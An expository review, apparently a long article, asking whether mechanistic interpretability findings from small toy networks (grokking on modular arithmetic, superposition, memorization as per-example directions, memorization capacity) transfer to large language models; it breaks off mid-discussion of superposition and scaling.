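# Do interpretability findings from overfit toy models transfer to models that generalize?

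## Toy models, memorization and what it means for a finding to transfer

Neural networks learn from examples, and nobody writes down the rules they follow. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. Much of the field's most detailed knowledge comes from very small networks trained on artificial problems, such as arithmetic on a few thousand pairs of numbers, in large part because large models are expensive to train. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of processors. Few researchers can afford to do that once, let alone repeat it with one condition changed at a time.

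The small networks, however, are trained very differently from language models. Many train on the same few examples thousands of times, and some only memorize them. A language model trains on trillions of words, most of them about once, and can answer questions that appear nowhere in its training text. Do explanations of the small networks also hold for language models?

Some findings transfer and others do not, depending on what they describe. Researchers have found several representations in language models that were first described in small networks, including overlapping directions for different properties and periodic codes for numbers. There is less evidence for the transfer of complete algorithms, since a language model may have several mechanisms for the same job, and less still for the timetable on which mechanisms form during training. The idea that a network memorizes by giving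 each training example its own direction has less support outside the small networks it came from. "Overfit" is also the wrong word for many of these small networks, since some of the best-known results come from ones that had generalized almost perfectly by the end of training.

### The basic terms

A toy model is a small network trained on an artificial task whose correct solution the researcher knows. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, or adjustable weights. They trained it to fill in missing entries in the table of a mathematical operation. One operation was division modulo 97, in arithmetic where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around like the hours on a clock. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did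 not show that 5 comes after 4.

Suppose half of the table serves as training data. Memorization is fitting those entries in a way that does not help with the others. A network that had only stored them would guess each remaining entry with about a 1 in 97 chance of being right. Generalization is correct behaviour on the entries that were not in the training data. Overfitting is fitting the training data well but doing poorly on unseen data from the same source. Memorization often accompanies overfitting but can occur without it. For example, a language model that can recite a software licence word for word has memorized it, but may still predict new text very well.

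In their most striking run, Power and colleagues saw accuracy on the training half become nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, while accuracy on the other half hardly moved until about step 100,000. The network was overfit for all that time, but by about a million steps it was close to perfect on the unseen half too. This pattern, in which generalization appears long after the network has fitted its training examples, is called grokking. It does not always happen. On one of the more irregular operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

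Weight decay is a training pressure that shrinks the weights, and so favours solutions that can do with small ones. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, gives the usual rule:

W(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) · W(t) − η · U(t)

Here W is a weight, U is the correction computed from the data at step t, η is the learning rate (the size of each step) and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.001 and λ at 1, every weight shrinks by a thousandth at each step unless U offsets the decay. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed for generalization, compared with most other changes to the training. Its exact role in grokking is less settled. Their million-step run used no weight decay, whereas Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, saw no grokking in their set-up without weight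 decay or something similar.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. The activations of one layer are a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. If mentions of the colour blue consistently move that point in one direction, that direction is only a candidate feature for blue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word "feature" for structures that both predict the presence of a concept and affect what the model does about it.

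A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example in language models is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, so after "A B C A B" it predicts "C". It uses two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first head gives each position the identity of the previous token (a word or piece of a word). The second uses this information to find where the current token occurred earlier and copies the token that came next.

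Researchers test whether a supposed feature or circuit matters by causal intervention, which means changing an internal activation or weight and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. In an example that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers find a direction for refusal by subtracting a chat model's average activations on requests it fulfils from its average on requests it refuses. Strengthening or weakening the activations along that direction can strongly alter how often the model refuses. This is evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it does not show how the refusal came about or rule out other routes to it.

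### Three ways to train a toy model

Researchers train toy models in three different ways, which can be called memorizing runs, grokking runs and unlimited-data runs. Discussions of "toy results" tend not to distinguish between them.

To make a network memorize, researchers train it on a small, fixed set of examples until it reproduces them. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) generated lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and trained a network to compress each list into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Each of the 50,000 updates used the whole training set. With few examples, the network stored the examples themselves instead of anything general about the lists. With many thousands, a network of the same design learned some of the underlying features, so whether it memorized depended on the amount of data.

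A grokking run also starts from a small fixed training set, but training continues until the network generalizes. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, showing it 30% of the 113 × 113 pairs, or roughly 3,800 sums. The network fitted these quickly but did badly on the rest for a long time, and generalized after about 10,000 of the 40,000 passes through the training data. This delay depends on training data being scarce. Power and colleagues saw it when the training set was close to the minimum the network needed to generalize, while with more data the training and test curves stayed much closer together.

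In an unlimited-data run, the computer generates new examples throughout training instead of drawing on a fixed set. The superposition toy model, the predecessor of the one Henighan and colleagues studied, was trained this way. Power and colleagues note that older work on copying, reversing and sorting sequences also typically used unlimited data. Because no particular example need recur, storing one does not help the network. Its errors come from having too little capacity to represent everything useful, so Henighan and colleagues describe this as an underfitting regime.

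"Overfit" therefore describes the memorizing runs and the early phase of the grokking runs. It does not describe a network that has finished grokking, because the gap between its results on training data and on unseen data has closed, or a network trained on unlimited data, where no such gap opens. The common objection that toy findings are artefacts of overfitting doesn't apply to the circuit for modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues found it in a network that answered unseen sums almost perfectly. A critic can still object that tens of thousands of passes over a single task is an unusual way to train a network, but answering that objection takes different evidence. Henighan and colleagues, however, study overfitting itself in their small-data results, so the question there is whether language models ever memorize in the same way.

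### How language-model pretraining differs

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models with downloadable weights, describes a recent pretraining recipe in some detail. The table compares this recipe with the three kinds of toy run. The toy models' parameter counts are calculated from their reported layer sizes.

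| | Memorizing run (Henighan and colleagues) | Grokking run (Nanda and colleagues) | Unlimited-data run | Pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 30,000 parameters | About 0.2 million parameters | Comparably small | 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token |
| Training data | Up to several hundred examples | About 3,800 sums | New examples without end | 33 trillion tokens |
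| Passes over the data | 50,000 | 40,000 | One at most | About one |
| Variety | Random lists from one recipe | One kind of sum | One artificial recipe | Web pages, code, mathematics, many languages, long documents |
| Weight decay (λ) | 0.01 | 1 | Not needed against memorization | 0.1 |
| Tasks learned at once | One | One | One | Very many |

The difference in size probably matters less than the ratio of parameters to data. The grokking network has about sixty parameters for every sum in its training set, so it has ample room to store them all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about twenty tokens per parameter, even counting the parameters that are idle at any given moment. It cannot store all of that text, and it benefits much more from learning regularities that hold across many texts.

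Weight decay differs between the toy models and large modern models more in its purpose than in its strength. The value of 0.1 in the last column lies between those of the two toy models, and Apte found the same value in the recipes of two other large open models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. The effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate, which multiplies the strength λ. By the rule given above, and ignoring the push from the data, a weight in the grokking network would halve in about 700 steps of a 40,000-step run. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the peak learning rate, it would halve in about 35,000 steps of a run of at least 350,000. Relative to the length of training, weight decay is about six times weaker there, but still considerable. As for its purpose, Apte argues that overfitting is unlikely with so much more data than weights, and that the main benefits of weight decay in modern training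 are stability and a lower final error. An account of grokking in which weight decay removes memorized answers therefore needs separate confirmation in large models, which may have few such answers to remove.

Pretraining also isn't strictly a single pass over the data. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, built a training set of 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, but they repeated the best material, allowing up to about seven copies of the highest-quality web text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, observe that repetition is growing because the supply of human text is not keeping up with computing power. In their experiments, a second pass was worth almost as much as fresh text. On average, repeated text fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes in runs with little data per parameter, and after about ten in runs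 with a lot. Further repetition can cause overfitting. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same data ended with a higher error on unseen text than the single pass would have given.

When data are scarce, the best training settings are also closer to those of toy models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that the best weight decay for a fixed, repeated body of text was thirty times standard practice. If standard practice means the 0.1 used for large open models, the best value was about 3, higher than Nanda and colleagues used. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a best value as high as 1.6 for a model of 30 million parameters trained on heavily repeated data. Toy training and pretraining therefore differ by degree, and the boundary between them is shifting. Still,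 ten passes over the data are far fewer than 40,000, and Barez and colleagues conclude that existing work on grokking has not shown that its quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining.

The difference in the last row of the table may be the hardest to account for. A toy model puts all its capacity into one task, and its error curve measures its progress on that task. A language model learns many skills at once, and they compete for the same weights, so one skill can appear abruptly while the average error declines smoothly.

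### Five things that could transfer

A toy result usually combines claims about a phenomenon, a representation, an algorithm, a course of training and a method of explanation. Any one of these may transfer without the rest, so saying that the result "holds in real models" does not specify which claims hold. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* borrows a distinction from the social sciences between internal validity, which is whether an experiment has identified a genuine cause in the systems it studied, and external validity, which is whether the finding holds for the training recipe one cares about. Toy experiments often have strong internal validity, because researchers can repeat them with little compute and already know the right answer. Their external validity is in doubt, and researchers have to establish it separately for each claim.

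A phenomenon is something we can observe without understanding the network's internals, such as grokking or word-for-word recitation of training text. To show that a phenomenon transfers, someone has to observe it, under the same definition, in a language model trained in the ordinary way. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. Grokking can therefore occur on natural data, but the runs that showed this were set up to produce it, so they aren't evidence that it occurs in ordinary pretraining.

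*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) shows why definitions need to stay constant. The researchers examined ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model trained in nearly a single pass over its data. They report local grokking, in which different groups of text reach a stable low error at different times and scores on related test questions rise later. To get this result, they had to adapt the terms, counting a text as memorized once the model's error on it becomes low and stays low. They acknowledge that this can happen before the model has read the text, and the definition used for toy models would count success on an unread text as generalization. Their result is informative about delays in pretraining, but it is not straightforwardly the toy-model phenomenon on a larger scale.

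A finding about a representation transfers if the language model's representation has the same form as the toy model's, for example if both encode numbers in the same geometric arrangement. Showing this requires both finding the arrangement in the language model and intervening on it, because information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. The evidence is good if changing the arrangement changes the model's answers in the predicted way.

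Claims about an algorithm require considerably more evidence. An algorithm is the series of steps that leads from the representation to the answer, and two networks can start from the same representation, and even give identical answers, while taking different steps. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 small networks trained to classify strings of parentheses. The training data were deliberately ambiguous, so a network could reach perfect accuracy on them by checking either that the string had as many opening as closing parentheses or that they nested properly. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but don't nest properly. Evidence that a language model uses a toy model's algorithm should therefore include the intermediate quantities that the algorithm requires, interventions on those quantities, and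 a test on inputs for which rival algorithms would give different answers. It need not include the same components in the same places. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm persisted, and Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats a shared function and a shared position as separate forms of correspondence.

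During training, the modular-addition network first memorizes answers, then gradually forms a general circuit, and then removes the memorized answers. Researchers cannot confirm a sequence like this by examining only a finished language model. They need copies of the model saved throughout training and a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals that tracks the mechanism as it forms. Intervening on how the mechanism forms is better still. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers changed the architecture of small language models so that the induction circuit could form more easily. The related ability then arrived earlier in deep models and appeared for the first time in one-layer models. Barez and colleagues also warn that nearly all evidence of early internal signs is retrospective, meaning that researchers identified the sign after they knew the outcome. A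 correct prediction made while a large model was still in training would be stronger evidence than several such reconstructions.

Finally, a method of explanation can transfer even if no particular finding does. For example, researchers can remove a component from any network to see what breaks. In a toy model they can check the result against a known solution, but most of what a language model does has no known solution. Researchers must instead test whether the method's explanations predict something new, such as the effect of an untried intervention or the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and whether they predict it better than simpler methods would. If a search of a language model fails to find a mechanism, that is evidence against the mechanism only to the extent that the same search succeeds in a network known to contain it.

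## Storing training examples instead of features

The idea that a network memorizes by giving each training example its own direction comes from a model small enough to draw on paper. The idea builds on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, where activity in one feature looks like slight activity in another.

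### The ReLU output model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a trained network would really use superposition. To be sure of the answer they had to know the true features, so they made them up. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

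h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wₖ of the weight matrix W is the direction for feature k in the compressed space. The hidden vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. To recover feature k, the network takes the dot product of h and Wₖ, which is large when they point the same way, and adds a bias bₖ. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the input x and the output x′.

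The bias and the ReLU make superposition workable. Suppose five features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced evenly at 72 degrees. If one feature is active at full strength, its two neighbours each get a reading of 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, although neither is present. A bias of −0.31 brings both false readings to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two features. The bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, but longer directions can compensate. This works only if features are rarely active together, since several small false readings can add up to a large one. When Elhage and colleagues left out the ReLU, the network kept only the m most important features.

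"Toy Models of Superposition" trained its models on unlimited data and found that sparse features settled into regular shapes, such as a pentagon. The paper cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### From a polygon of examples to a pentagon of features

Henighan and colleagues trained the same network on a fixed training set. They had in mind a language model that can recite a passage word for word. Such a model could use one neuron (a single unit of the network) for each passage, but that would waste an enormous number of neurons. Memorized passages are good candidates for superposition because only one is relevant at a time, so they cannot interfere with each other.

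Each of the 10,000 features in their lists was zero with probability 0.999, so a typical list had about ten nonzero entries. The researchers rescaled every list to have length 1 as a vector. The training set had T lists, and the hidden space had two dimensions.

With a small training set, the columns of W form a shapeless scatter, while the hidden vectors of the training examples lie at the corners of a regular polygon, with one corner per example. Each example has its own direction, called a data-point feature. With several thousand examples, the hidden vectors are scattered, and the columns of W for five of the 10,000 features form a pentagon, much as they do with unlimited data. The network largely fails to represent the other features. At sizes in between, neither the columns nor the hidden vectors form a clean pattern.

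The small-data solution makes some sense, because six lists offer hardly anything general to learn. They contain about sixty active features in total, and nearly all of these occur in only one list. Two random lists share an active feature only about 1% of the time, whereas two pages of English share many words. With so little overlap, the lists themselves are the most compact description of the data. Henighan and colleagues say that they chose the set-up to produce the most extreme version of the effect, and the near-total lack of overlap is a large part of what makes it extreme.

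To follow the change from one solution to the other, they measured how much of the hidden space each example has to itself. The dimensionality of example i is

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is its hidden vector, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i itself. Take six examples at the corners of a hexagon, each with a hidden vector of length r. Measured from one of them, the six lie at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 1, ½, −½, −1, −½ and ½, and their squares add up to 3. The dimensionality is therefore r² / 3r², or 1/3. Six examples with a third of a dimension each use up the two dimensions available, and in general T examples get 2/T each.

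The same formula works for features if the columns of W replace the hidden vectors. Each feature in the pentagon should then have a dimensionality of 2/5. The measured values are noticeably lower. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the other 9,995 features, whose tiny contributions to the sum add up.

As the training set grew, error on new lists rose around the transition and then fell, a pattern known as double descent. These changes were small. Every list has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a squared error of exactly 1. At the peak the error was about 1.01, slightly worse than outputting zeros. After the transition, even perfect recovery of five features would lower the error by only about 0.0005, because five features account for one two-thousandth of the squared length of a typical list. When the two-dimensional model generalizes, it therefore learns only a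 very small part of the data's true structure.

Henighan and colleagues also found double descent in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. In some regions, adding either data or hidden dimensions made the error worse. Stronger weight decay weakened the effect. However, *Double Descent Demystified* produces the same peak in ordinary linear regression and traces it to three conditions, and removing any one of them eliminates the peak. A peak in the error of a larger network would therefore not show that the network had stored examples as directions.

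### Why exact memorization needs larger and larger weights

Henighan and colleagues note that the ReLU output model could memorize any number of examples in two dimensions, provided that the examples have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and the computer has unlimited numerical precision. An idealized calculation illustrates what this would cost. Suppose that no two training examples have a nonzero entry in the same place. Let feature k be active in example i, with value xᵢₖ. To reconstruct the training set exactly, the network has to satisfy

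Wₖ · hᵢ + bₖ = xᵢₖ

so that it outputs the right value for example i, and

Wₖ · hⱼ + bₖ ≤ 0

for every other example j, so that ReLU gives zero. Now multiply both lines by xᵢₖ and add them up over all the features active in example i. The sum of xᵢₖWₖ is the hidden vector hᵢ, and the sum of xᵢₖ² is 1 because the example has length 1. Writing c for the sum of xᵢₖbₖ gives

|hᵢ|² + c = 1 and hᵢ · hⱼ + c ≤ 0

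and subtracting one from the other leaves |hᵢ|² − hᵢ · hⱼ ≥ 1. In a regular polygon all the hidden vectors have the same length |h|, and the angle between neighbours is 2π/T. The squared length therefore has to be at least

|h|² ≥ 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

For six examples this minimum is 2, which the hexagon achieves. With c = −1, an example's own reading is 2 − 1 = 1, its neighbours' readings are 2 × ½ − 1 = 0, and the rest are negative. For 30 examples the minimum is about 46. For large training sets it grows roughly as T²/20, because the corners get closer together and the polygon has to be larger to keep neighbours apart. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is T|h|², which grows even faster, from 12 for six examples to nearly 1,400 for 30.

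Random lists only approximate these conditions, and a few pairs among thirty lists probably share a feature. In the experiment, the hidden vectors were longest at about 30 examples. Since the minimum keeps rising with T, the network can't have reconstructed much larger training sets exactly.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found evidence against the idea that memorization ends when weight decay no longer allows such large weights.

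### Replications and repeated examples

Henighan and colleagues published two outside replications together with their own results. Jermyn found the same three regimes, but the general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the messy middle regime began at about 100 instead of 700. In that regime, the error on new lists rose as high as 5,000, which means the answers were wildly wrong, compared with 1.01 in the original, where they were nearly blank. Neither side could find the cause, although the original researchers suspected a difference in the training settings. They were not very concerned, because they cared whether the transition existed, not where it occurred. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the discrepancy is a reason not to extrapolate the toy model's numbers to anything else.

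Marius Hobbhahn changed the set-up to 1,000 features with a sparsity of 0.99 and found arrangements of features and hidden vectors very similar to the original ones. He also found double descent with other loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) and with an additional ReLU between the layers.

Jermyn then asked what determines when the general features appear. Networks trained at very different sparsities switched to them at about the same expected number of appearances per feature, T(1 − S), which was roughly ten. This fits the hypothesis that a network can learn a feature only after it has appeared several times in different combinations, which let the network distinguish it from the features that appear with it. Stronger weight decay made no apparent difference, although it should have moved the transition to smaller training sets if memorization ends because weight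 decay limits the weights.

This rule fits the other results fairly well. At a sparsity of 0.999, a feature appears about ten times in 10,000 examples, which is between the thresholds of 5,000 and 20,000 in the two versions of the experiment. Hobbhahn's features were ten times as common, and *More findings on maximal data dimension* reports double descent at a training set one tenth the size. The rule was less exact in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn thought it might be incomplete.

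Another of Jermyn's experiments is closer to language model training, where some passages appear many times in the text. Jermyn trained the two-dimensional network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn the general pentagon, and repeated one of them. Two or three copies changed nothing. With five copies, the repeated example occupied one corner of the pentagon, next to four ordinary features. When several examples were repeated, they occupied several corners. With more than five repeated examples, they filled the whole pentagon and the network learned no general features. Data-point features and general features can therefore exist in the same network and compete for the same space.

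Jermyn also gave a rough argument for how many copies of an example a network needs before it memorizes it. A feature appears in T(1 − S) examples, so learning it helps that many times. An example has about n(1 − S) active features, so if it occurs R times, memorizing it recovers Rn(1 − S) feature values. The two benefits are equal when R = T/n, regardless of sparsity. By this argument, the threshold depends on the example's share of the training set, so doubling the amount of other data doubles the number of copies needed. The measurements were noisy but followed R = 0.4 × T/n when T/n was large. At smaller values, the network needed more copies than that. Some networks close to the threshold memorized the repeated example early in training but later lost it.

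### Looking for data-point features in larger networks

Henighan and colleagues called their account of memorization naive and left open whether it "generalizes at all to real models". Their paper includes one small test of this by coauthor Chris Olah, using a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Olah's measure, maximal data dimensionality, is based on the direction in which one example's activation stands out most from the other examples' activations. A memorized example should score high because it has a direction nearly to itself.

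Hobbhahn obtained a similar curve of scores in *More findings on maximal data dimension*, and the highest-scoring digits did look like exceptions. But training the network from random weights hardly changed the curve. A random network has not memorized anything, so a high score alone doesn't show memorization. The measure probably largely reflects how unusual an image is, since an odd input tends to produce odd activations whatever the weights. Digits misclassified during training were also spread across the whole range of scores, although Hobbhahn had expected them to score low. Hobbhahn still thought the measure captures something meaningful.

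The simpler formula, the one worked through for the hexagon, did no better in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025). They trained ordinary feed-forward networks on an artificial function, once with the correct answers and once with the answers shuffled. Shuffling leaves only the individual examples to learn. With 20,000 examples, the error on new inputs was almost zero in the network trained on correct answers and 6.4 in the one trained on shuffled answers. The dimensionality of the training examples, the most obvious tool for finding data-point features, should have distinguished between the two networks but did not. Göring and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to carry the formula over from the toy model to such networks, so the fault may lie in their version of it.

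Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, looked at behaviour instead. They trained image classifiers on photographs with random labels and asked whether the networks work like lookup tables with independent entries. If so, the number of times a network must see an image to memorize it should not depend on how many other images there are. They found that this number fell as the training set grew. The passes needed to reach 95% accuracy on the training set were about 35 plus 75,000 divided by the number of images, or about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000.

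Attri and Guth conclude that the network does not store the images completely independently, but their formula also allows a less surprising explanation. Multiplied by the number of images, it gives a total of 35 viewings per image plus a fixed 75,000 viewings. This would happen if every run needed some time to get going and then a constant number of viewings to store each image. The fixed part was almost the same with correct labels, random labels and images of pure noise, which fits this explanation. But the effect also occurred with random labels when the researchers increased the batch size (the number of images per update) and the learning rate along with the training set, so a fixed number of updates at the start may not be the full explanation. Their other main result was that networks that had memorized the same random labels from different starting weights disagreed about new images.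 This rules out a simple kind of lookup table, in which each network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image and all the networks measure similarity the same way.

The most direct support for data-point features comes from image generators. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. They began with a toy version, a two-layer network that removes noise from images. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images differ enough from each other, one possible solution to the training problem stores a scaled copy of each image in the weights of one unit. A training image then activates almost only the unit that stores it. With far more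 images than units, the weights instead capture the main ways in which the images vary, and each image activates several units. When the training set contains duplicates, there is a solution with both kinds of unit, much as in Jermyn's experiment. Networks trained on photographs of faces behaved as the theory predicts, with the faces themselves appearing in the weights after training on five faces but not after training on 10,000.

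Zhang and colleagues then studied full-size models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Images that the model had memorized produced "spiky" activations, with a few very large values, while the activations for original images were more even. Using this difference, they could identify 96% of memorized images with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tried to change the style of images by adding a direction to the activations. As they increased the strength of this direction, original images changed gradually, but memorized ones changed abruptly.

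These results fit the data-point picture better than anything else outside the toy models, but they don't confirm it. In the proof, every memorized image has its own unit, so there is no superposition. In Stable Diffusion, the evidence is about the general shape of the activations, and a spiky pattern may not be unique to one image. Large activations can also have other causes. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes a single very large activation that developed as networks recovered their performance on new data, after they had already fitted the noisy training examples. The same networks learned the noisy examples later than the clean ones and increasingly separated the two in their outer layers. This is some evidence that a network that otherwise generalizes can represent memorized exceptions separately, although a separate region for noisy examples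 is a much weaker finding than a separate direction for each one.

### How much a language model can memorize

The clearest parallel to the toy results in language models is in how much they memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of models built like GPT, the design behind most chatbots. A model may predict a sentence of ordinary text well because it has stored the sentence or because it has learned the language. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized.

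They measured memorization in bits, using the link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns a string a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the string can be encoded in 100 bits using that model. Without a model, a string of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. If a trained model reduces this to 100, its weights must hold the other 604 bits. Adding up these savings over the training set gives the total the model has memorized. As the training set grows, this total rises and then levels off, and the level it reaches is the model's capacity.

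The result was about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,000 of the strings in the example. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used very little of the added precision to memorize.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, in amounts ranging from well below the models' capacity to well above it. They separated what a model had learned about its particular training texts, which they call unintended memorization, from what it had learned about the language in general. Models memorized until they reached capacity. Once the data exceeded that capacity, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize, and the error on new text went through a double descent at about the same point. The researchers' "one theory" is that a full model can save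 space only by sharing information between examples. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the capacity figure but no longer calls the change "grokking". That is an improvement, because the change depends on the amount of data, whereas grokking is delayed generalization during training on a fixed amount.

The transition from memorizing to generalizing therefore occurs in language models, at least in those of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained on fixed sets of text. It also occurs in image generators. In *Memorization to Generalization* (2025), larger diffusion models needed larger training sets before they stopped reproducing their training images, as one would expect if capacity sets the limit. But Morris and colleagues calculated their figures from the probabilities that models assign to text, and any storage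 method that saved the same number of bits would give the same result. Their evidence supports the transition but doesn't show whether each stored text has its own direction.

The transition from storing examples to learning general features may also differ between the toy model and language models. In language models, it comes when the training data exceed the model's capacity. In Jermyn's experiments with the two-dimensional network, general features appeared once each had occurred about ten times, and tightening the limit on the weights made no difference. These two explanations would lead to different predictions for a very large model trained on text in which some facts are extremely rare.

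Modern language models are pretrained on a very large amount of data relative to their size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about twenty training tokens per parameter, so it could store less than a fifth of a bit per token if the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured held for its very different architecture. The small-data polygon is therefore a poor picture of such a model as a whole. Jermyn's mixed network, with a few repeated examples among general features, is more plausible. To test it, researchers would need to find a direction in a language model that is active only for one memorized passage, then show that removing it makes the model forget only that passage. Finding the parts of a model that hold memorized text is a step towards such a test, but a part can hold a passage without having a separate direction for it.

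## The geometry of features when there are more features than dimensions

The pentagon that Henighan and colleagues obtained from several thousand examples is one of the shapes that the ReLU output model forms when it trains on unlimited data. Language models also have more features to represent than dimensions, but they may not form the same shapes, because the toy model's features occur independently of one another, unlike the words and concepts in real text.

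### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network gives the features opposite directions, so the hidden number is h = f₁ − f₂, and it outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only the first is active, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, because the ReLU turns −1 into zero. The network fails only when both features are active, since they cancel and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability p², and both outputs are then wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 2p². A network that stores only one feature has an average error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, but it increases the error when p is above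 one half.

Three features fit into two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees. Each active feature then gives the other two a reading of −½, which the ReLU removes. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

Elhage and colleagues trained larger versions with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. As they varied the sparsity, the values clustered at a few fractions: ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted). The network divides its dimensions among small groups of features at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with others in its own group. Opposite pairs appeared over a wide range of sparsity. All the interference in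 a pair is negative, so the ReLU removes it without the negative bias that a pentagon needs.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that such shapes must form in the toy model once the features use up all the available capacity. The shapes therefore follow from the toy model's assumptions, and whether they should appear elsewhere depends on how far those assumptions hold.

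Three assumptions matter most. The first is that features are sparse. When features are active most of the time, the network keeps only as many as it has dimensions. The second is that features are independent and equally common. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon of five rarer, the other four moved towards it, and eventually the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, leaving out the rare feature. When features tended to occur together, the network put them at right angles if it had room and side by side if it did not. When space was very short, it merged them into a single direction. The third is that the toy model has to reconstruct the value of every feature. A language model instead has to predict the next token, and can discard any distinction that does not help it do so.

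### Overlap and width in language models

As language models get larger, their prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) proposed that overlap between features explains much of this. They trained the ReLU output model on features of unequal frequency and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition.

With ordinary weight decay, superposition was weak. The network represented the most common features and dropped the others, so its error was roughly the total frequency of the features it dropped. How quickly the error fell with the number of dimensions, m, therefore depended on the distribution of feature frequencies. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the error falls at best as about 1/m^(α−1).

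To get strong superposition, Liu and colleagues replaced weight decay with a pressure that moves every feature vector towards length 1. The network then represented all the features, and its error came from their overlaps. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m, and when there are far more directions than dimensions, even the best arrangement is only slightly better. Doubling the width m should therefore halve the error whatever the exact feature frequencies, and it did, except when the frequencies were very uneven (α above about 1.5).

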